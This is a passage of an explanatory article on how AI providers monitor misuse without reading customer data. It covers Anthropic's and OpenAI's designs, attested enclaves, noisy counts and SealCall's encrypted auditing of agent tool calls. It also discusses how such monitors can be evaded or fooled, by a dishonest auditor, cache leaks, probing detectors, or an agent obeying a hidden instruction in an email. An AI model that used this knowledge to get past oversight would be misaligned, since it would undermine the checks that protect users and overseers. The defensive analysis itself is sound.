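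Help Net Security reports that regulated companies understood the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Storing data with Anthropic required them to notify their customers and rework contracts. Many also have rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports, and those rules didn't allow access by Anthropic's reviewers.

### Two ways to leave the data with the customer

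OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic followed on September 1 with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Both systems let customers keep the stored conversations while the provider's software searches them for patterns.

| | Anthropic's 30-day storage | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
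| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic or the cloud company that resells its models | In the customer's own cloud account | On infrastructure the customer controls, or with OpenAI |
| Encryption keys | Customer's own keys optional for eligible organisations | Customer's own keys | Customer's own keys |
| What the provider's staff see | Flagged conversations | No conversations | Category and severity of each alert |
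| Who reviews an alert | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer | The customer investigates, and OpenAI decides on enforcement |
| Main exceptions | Flagged or legally required data stays longer | Customers must opt in to each protection | Staff review images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |

The last exception exists because US law requires providers to report such material. OpenAI keeps the flagged images for manual review even under zero data retention.

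The designs differ most in what happens after an alert. OpenAI receives a signal that it can use to restrict or close an account, even if the customer does nothing. Anthropic's design sends the alert to the customer. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's 30-day storage, saying that OpenAI's approach leaves the case with the customer and the alert with the vendor. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced a week later, leaves both with the customer.

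A provider's software can still read data protected by a customer's key. OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ* describes an existing scheme in which OpenAI creates one key to encrypt the data, and the customer's key encrypts that key. OpenAI never holds the customer's key and needs the customer's permission to use it for decryption. The August announcement does not specify whether Private Safety Processing works the same way. In any such system, though, software has to decrypt a conversation before it can look for ransomware in it. The customer's privacy then depends on which programs may request decryption and on who can change those programs.

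### Availability and exceptions

The Russian technology site iXBT reported on November 28 that OpenAI had begun rolling out Private Safety Processing in September (*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, 2026). The article also describes Anthropic opening a beta version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to business customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, which lists models added as late as November 9, still describes a phased rollout starting in autumn 2026. The two accounts are compatible if the beta is the first phase.

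In the meantime, Anthropic is offering eligible customers temporary zero data retention for their own internal applications of the Fable models. For these customers, it is accepting the blind spot that it introduced storage to remove. Its real-time classifiers still check their requests, and it can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it.

OpenAI's developer documentation lists zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an option for customers who set up their own storage. It also describes two arrangements that OpenAI can impose on a specific customer for a specific model after written notice. In Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and staff may read it only if the law requires them to. In Safety Retention, staff may read content that the classifiers have flagged.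 OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Safety Retention lets OpenAI look at evidence when an alert isn't enough. But the customer gets written notice first. If the technician handles the clinic's account, he would learn that OpenAI was about to start reading flagged conversations, and could stop or move to another provider.

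### Trusted execution environments

On an ordinary server, an administrator can usually read any program's memory. A trusted execution environment is isolated hardware that hides a program's data from the machine's operator and can prove to others which program it is running. Meta uses such hardware to process WhatsApp messages and calls this proof attestation. It also lists code integrity as a requirement, meaning that unauthorised people cannot add, remove or alter the code.

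Suppose a provider writes a program that reads conversations and releases only alerts.

1. The provider publishes the code. Anyone can compute the program's fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the program changes. Suppose it is 7F3A.
2. The hardware computes the fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs the result with a key from the chip's manufacturer.
3. A separate key service checks the signature. It releases the key to the conversations only if the fingerprint is 7F3A.
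4. The program decrypts a conversation inside the isolated hardware, analyses it and releases an alert or nothing.

If an employee adds a line that copies every conversation to another machine, the fingerprint becomes something else, such as C91E, and the key service refuses. (Real fingerprints are much longer, so that nobody can find a second program with the same one.)

Attestation doesn't establish that the program protects privacy, because a program that published every transcript would also have a valid fingerprint. Someone has to read the code, and the key service has to accept only versions that pass this review. For a system based on a language model, the reviewers also need to know the model and its instructions, because the same code could be used with the instruction "report cyberattacks" or "report illnesses".

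Google has built a system that deals with this last problem by limiting the output. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use on transcripts from Recorder, a Pixel phone app, whose users have agreed to help improve it. Each phone encrypts its transcripts and specifies which processing steps may decrypt them. The service that manages the decryption keys runs in a trusted execution environment, and phones can check its code against a tamper-resistant public log.

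A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, also running in a trusted execution environment, then sorts each transcript into a topic, such as reminders or business meetings. The system counts the transcripts in each topic, adds noise (ε = 1 per user in the published example), and releases only the noisy counts to Google.

The isolated hardware and the noise protect against different readers.

| System | Can the operator read a conversation? | Can the result expose one user? |
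|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server, exact counts | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary server, noisy counts | Yes | Only within the limit set by ε |
| Trusted execution environment, exact counts or individual alerts | No, if the isolation holds | Yes |
| Trusted execution environment, noisy counts | No, if the isolation holds | Only within the limit set by ε |

The system in the last row removes the main weakness of the central model of differential privacy, that users must trust whoever holds the exact data. The guarantee also holds for any question a developer puts to the language model. Someone at Google could ask which users have chemotherapy on Tuesdays, and the noisy count would still reveal little about any one of them. Clio, by contrast, relies on models to follow instructions to leave out private details.

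An auditor could use such a system to learn that requests for ransomware had increased. The system couldn't identify the technician, because differential privacy limits detection in the same way as exposure. To release an alert about him, the provider would have to leave out the noise, which would put the system in the third row of the table.

The computing required is another obstacle. Lagzdin and Ramage run their small model on ordinary AMD processors and expect richer analyses once they can confidentially use faster chips such as Google's TPUs. A chatbot provider would need to check far more text, probably with a stronger model.

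OpenAI is testing trusted execution environments, which its August announcement does not mention, in a separate product called Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the product keeps prompts and responses encrypted in isolated hardware while the main model processes them. The test began in November with a small group of customers. *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how the product works technically. Anthropic has described early research on a similar design but has not promised a product. If these systems keep the provider from seeing a request even during processing, the misuse checks will have to run inside the isolated hardware too.

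### Auditing encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that it can't decrypt. In a simplified version, someone who wants a server to add 5 and 7 without seeing them first adds a secret number to each, 100 and 200, and sends the server 105 and 207. The server returns the sum, 312, and the sender subtracts 300 to get 12. Practical schemes hide the data much better and also allow multiplication, but they are slow.

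*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces SealCall, which uses this kind of encryption to check what an AI agent is about to do. It is meant for companies that hire a specialist service to audit their agents. To judge whether an agent may send a price list to a customer, for example, the auditor needs the user's instructions, the recipient and the source of the prices, and the company may not want to reveal any of them.

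SealCall divides the work among three domains. In the first, the agent proposes a tool call, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In the second, the user's own controller reads the proposal and its context, holds the secret key, and decides whether to allow the call. In the third, the auditor's server receives only encrypted data and returns an encrypted result.

The controller selects the relevant parts of the agent's history and combines them with the task and the proposed call into a vector. The server compares this encrypted vector with encrypted reference vectors from earlier unsafe calls by multiplying the numbers in the same position and adding the products. For example, if the proposed call's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the references are (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), the results are 0.96 and 0.6.

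- Similarity to the first reference: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- Similarity to the second: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

The server can't read either result. The controller decrypts both and blocks the call if the higher one reaches a threshold such as 0.9. It also checks that the agent hasn't changed the call in the meantime. Luo and colleagues timed a configuration with 16 references and vectors of 256 numbers each.

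SealCall had an F1 of 0.840 on 1,252 tool calls from two public benchmarks, 535 of which were unsafe. F1 combines the share of unsafe calls that a detector blocks with the share of blocked calls that are unsafe. SealCall wrongly blocked 11.2% of the safe calls, which together with its F1 implies that it blocked about 83% of the unsafe ones. The table compares it with two standard classifiers that used the same inputs. The times are for one representative model of each type.

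| Method | F1 | Safe calls blocked | Time for encrypted scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SealCall's similarity scores | 0.840 | 11.2% | 0.176 seconds |
| Logistic regression | 0.913 | 8.9% | 0.043 seconds |
| Support vector machine | 0.905 | 5.2% | 15.267 seconds |

Logistic regression, a weighted sum of the inputs, was more accurate than SealCall and four times as fast. SealCall's advantage is that the controller can look at the past unsafe call most similar to the new one.

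Encryption itself did not reduce accuracy, since the decisions on encrypted and unencrypted data matched in all 760 comparisons. But encrypted scoring takes roughly 9,000 times as long as unencrypted scoring, which takes about 19 millionths of a second. Including the time to prepare the vector, each call takes 0.663 seconds on average, before any network delay. That may be acceptable for an agent that sends a few emails, but an agent that makes thousands of calls would slow down noticeably.

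SealCall's detection results are less impressive than its encryption. With thresholds set to target a 10% false alarm rate, a classifier that used only the tool's name had an F1 of 0.846, compared with 0.812 for SealCall. An auditor could apparently have done as well on these benchmarks by asking only for the name of the tool used in each call, without encryption. The name would be much less useful at the clinic, where the assistant might use the same command to delete an old log or the backups.

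Luo and colleagues also built 80 scenarios in which the proposed call stayed the same and only the user's permission changed. Each scenario had a safe and an unsafe version, each worded in two ways, for four cases in total. SealCall did not get all four right in any scenario, so it would be a poor way to check whether the clinic had agreed to a test of its defences.

The privacy claim assumes that the auditor is curious but follows the protocol. A dishonest server could return an encrypted score of zero for every call, and the controller would let everything through. Luo and colleagues suggest adding a method that proves the calculation correct. The controller could also run a partial check that takes less computation, by including some calls that it knows are unsafe. The server can't recognise these calls from their encrypted contents, so the controller would soon catch a server that always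 returned zero. The auditor can still see when requests arrive.

For misuse, a bigger limitation is that the user controls the key and decides how to act on the result. This suits a company whose agent might obey a hidden instruction in an email, but it does nothing against the technician if he runs the controller, because he can ignore the result and the auditor never sees it.

### What repeated alerts reveal

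An alert can reveal private information even when the system keeps its input secret. An alert from the clinic's small account may be enough to identify the technician, just as a weekly count for that account would be. Encryption and isolated hardware do not prevent this, because the system is meant to release the alert.

A provider that can change the detector can learn much more without any employee reading the conversation. If it is allowed to run 20 yes-or-no checks on the same stored conversation, the results can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰). The first check could be whether the user is ill, and the second whether the illness is cancer.

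OpenAI describes its signal as narrowly defined and similar to what its existing systems already report. This limits what one alert reveals, but not what a series of alerts reveals. Adding noise to each alert would provably limit what the series reveals, but would make alerts about individuals useless. A provider could instead fix the categories in advance, publish every change to the detector in a log like Google's, and limit how often the software may examine one conversation. If the data sits in the customer's own cloud account, the customer's access log can show that the software opened the same file 20 times, but not what it searched for.

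### Appeals against an alert

A category and a severity give a provider little basis for judging whether an alert is correct. If the software flagged 90% of the 40 offenders among a million users, and 0.1% of everyone else, only about one alert in 29 would be correct. Staff could quickly clear many of the innocent users if they could read the conversations, but an alert with only "cyber misuse, high severity" looks the same for the extortionist and the careful contractor.

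OpenAI says customers can investigate in their own systems and share relevant information if they want to appeal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that the company had given few details about false positives. The process also puts the burden on the accused customer. The clinic could clear the technician by handing over the whole conversation, but that would also disclose his illness. If it sent only an excerpt, OpenAI couldn't be sure that the rest was harmless, or that nobody had edited the text while the clinic stored it.

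Providers could solve the second problem by keeping a fingerprint of each message, computed from the text and a random number that only the customer stores. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful by itself, but an edited message would not match it. The clinic could then disclose the messages about encryption and its written consent while withholding the one about chemotherapy, and OpenAI could confirm that the disclosed messages were authentic. It would still have to trust the clinic's account of the withheld message.

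In the summary of a conference talk, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*). He still argues that the technology can improve both safety and privacy, because it offers stronger guarantees than a written policy and removes the need for routine staff access.

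### Customers who review their own alerts

The technician looks after the veterinary clinic's computers, so if the clinic used Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an alert about his own request could go straight to him.

A large bank, by contrast, has a security department that can investigate an employee, and it wants to know if someone has stolen its access key. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic has seen misuse with stolen business credentials, which is hard to spot because each request looks ordinary. The bank can more easily tell than Anthropic, for example, that the employee whose key made the requests was on holiday. Wells Fargo's chief information security officer welcomed the arrangement, in which the bank keeps its data and Anthropic runs the detection. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important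 globally.

Those customers are unlikely to be criminal organisations. But a front company set up to attack others would receive its own alerts, and could use them to learn which requests trigger the detector. Anthropic could counter this by sending a copy of severe alerts to its own enforcement software, though public descriptions don't make clear whether it does. OpenAI's design handles a dishonest customer better, since OpenAI receives the category and severity in any case and can impose Safety Retention if it needs to see more.

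Separate storage may also hide campaigns that involve several customers. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that Private Safety Processing should address. Comparing alerts from different customers could reveal such coordination, for instance if five accounts triggered the same category in one week. But the search-engine spammers that Anthropic found with Clio broke no rules in any single conversation, so they would have set off no alerts to compare. To find them, the software would have to analyse conversations from many customers together, and each customer would have to allow this use of its data.

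An offender can also spread a task over time. Anthropic has not disclosed how far back the software looks, according to Help Net Security. In the earlier example, five suspicious conversations together put the probability of guilt at about 1%. If they were ten days apart and the software looked back 30 days, it would never consider more than three at once, and the probability would be only about 0.1%. A system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information, as Gogia told CBINEWS. The provider could keep a running score for each account after deleting the text, but that would be a longer history of the user in another form.

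### When isolation fails

Lagzdin and Ramage qualify their privacy claims by noting "known weaknesses" in current trusted execution environments. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that such systems offer real benefits but still require users to trust the maker of the hardware, the companies that run the network and the abuse monitoring itself. End-to-end encryption between two people requires less trust, because no server needs to read the message.

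Encrypting a program's memory also doesn't by itself hide the program's activity in the processor's cache. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes an attack that recovered a model's replies from this kind of activity.

A security failure would be more serious here than for a weekly count, because the software has to read everything. A thief who broke its isolation could get whole conversations rather than only numbers. A system that fetches one conversation, checks it and erases it from memory exposes less text than one that keeps a month of traffic decrypted. If customers hold the keys, they can also withdraw permission to decrypt when they hear of a break-in, which protects everything the thief hasn't already read.

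Software updates create a more ordinary risk. Every update changes the program's fingerprint, so someone must approve the new version before the key service will accept it. A provider that approves its own updates could approve one that copies conversations. Google's public log makes such a version hard to hide, but only if someone outside the company reads the log and the code.

### What outsiders have checked

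The evidence for these systems comes mostly from the people who built them.

| System | Main privacy claim | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day storage | Only approved reviewers can read flagged data | Eligible customers can get logs of access to their data |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | No Anthropic employee reads the conversations | Customers can monitor access to their own storage |
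| Private Safety Processing | Staff see only the category and severity of an alert | Customers who provide the storage can monitor access to it |
| Google's private insights | Only noisy counts leave the isolated hardware | Anyone can inspect the code, rebuild it and compare it with the attested version |
| SealCall | The auditor can't read its inputs | Other researchers can examine the published protocol and the assumptions behind its privacy argument |

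Google's claims are the easiest to check, although inviting people to inspect code doesn't mean that anyone has completed an inspection. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported in August that the technical details of OpenAI's system were not yet public. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to a technical white paper and a setup guide, and Anthropic has a white paper on the threats to its stored data. Outsiders can use white papers to criticise a design, but not to confirm that a company is running it. Gogia thinks OpenAI's design is feasible and that verifying it is the difficult part.

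There appears to be no public, independent measurement of how many attacks either company's system misses or how many innocent customers it flags. Customers could supply some of this evidence. A bank could have its security staff stage an attack over several weeks to see whether an alert arrived, and could count how many alerts turned out to be false. The results would cover only that bank's traffic, and Anthropic or OpenAI would have to agree to the staged attack beforehand so that the company didn't close the bank's account.

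Auditors inside the companies could go further. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on November 16 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems, with a secure environment on site. If that work extends to Private Safety Processing, the assessors could plant attacks spread over several accounts and compare the running software with the published description. They could do both with invented conversations, without seeing those of real customers.
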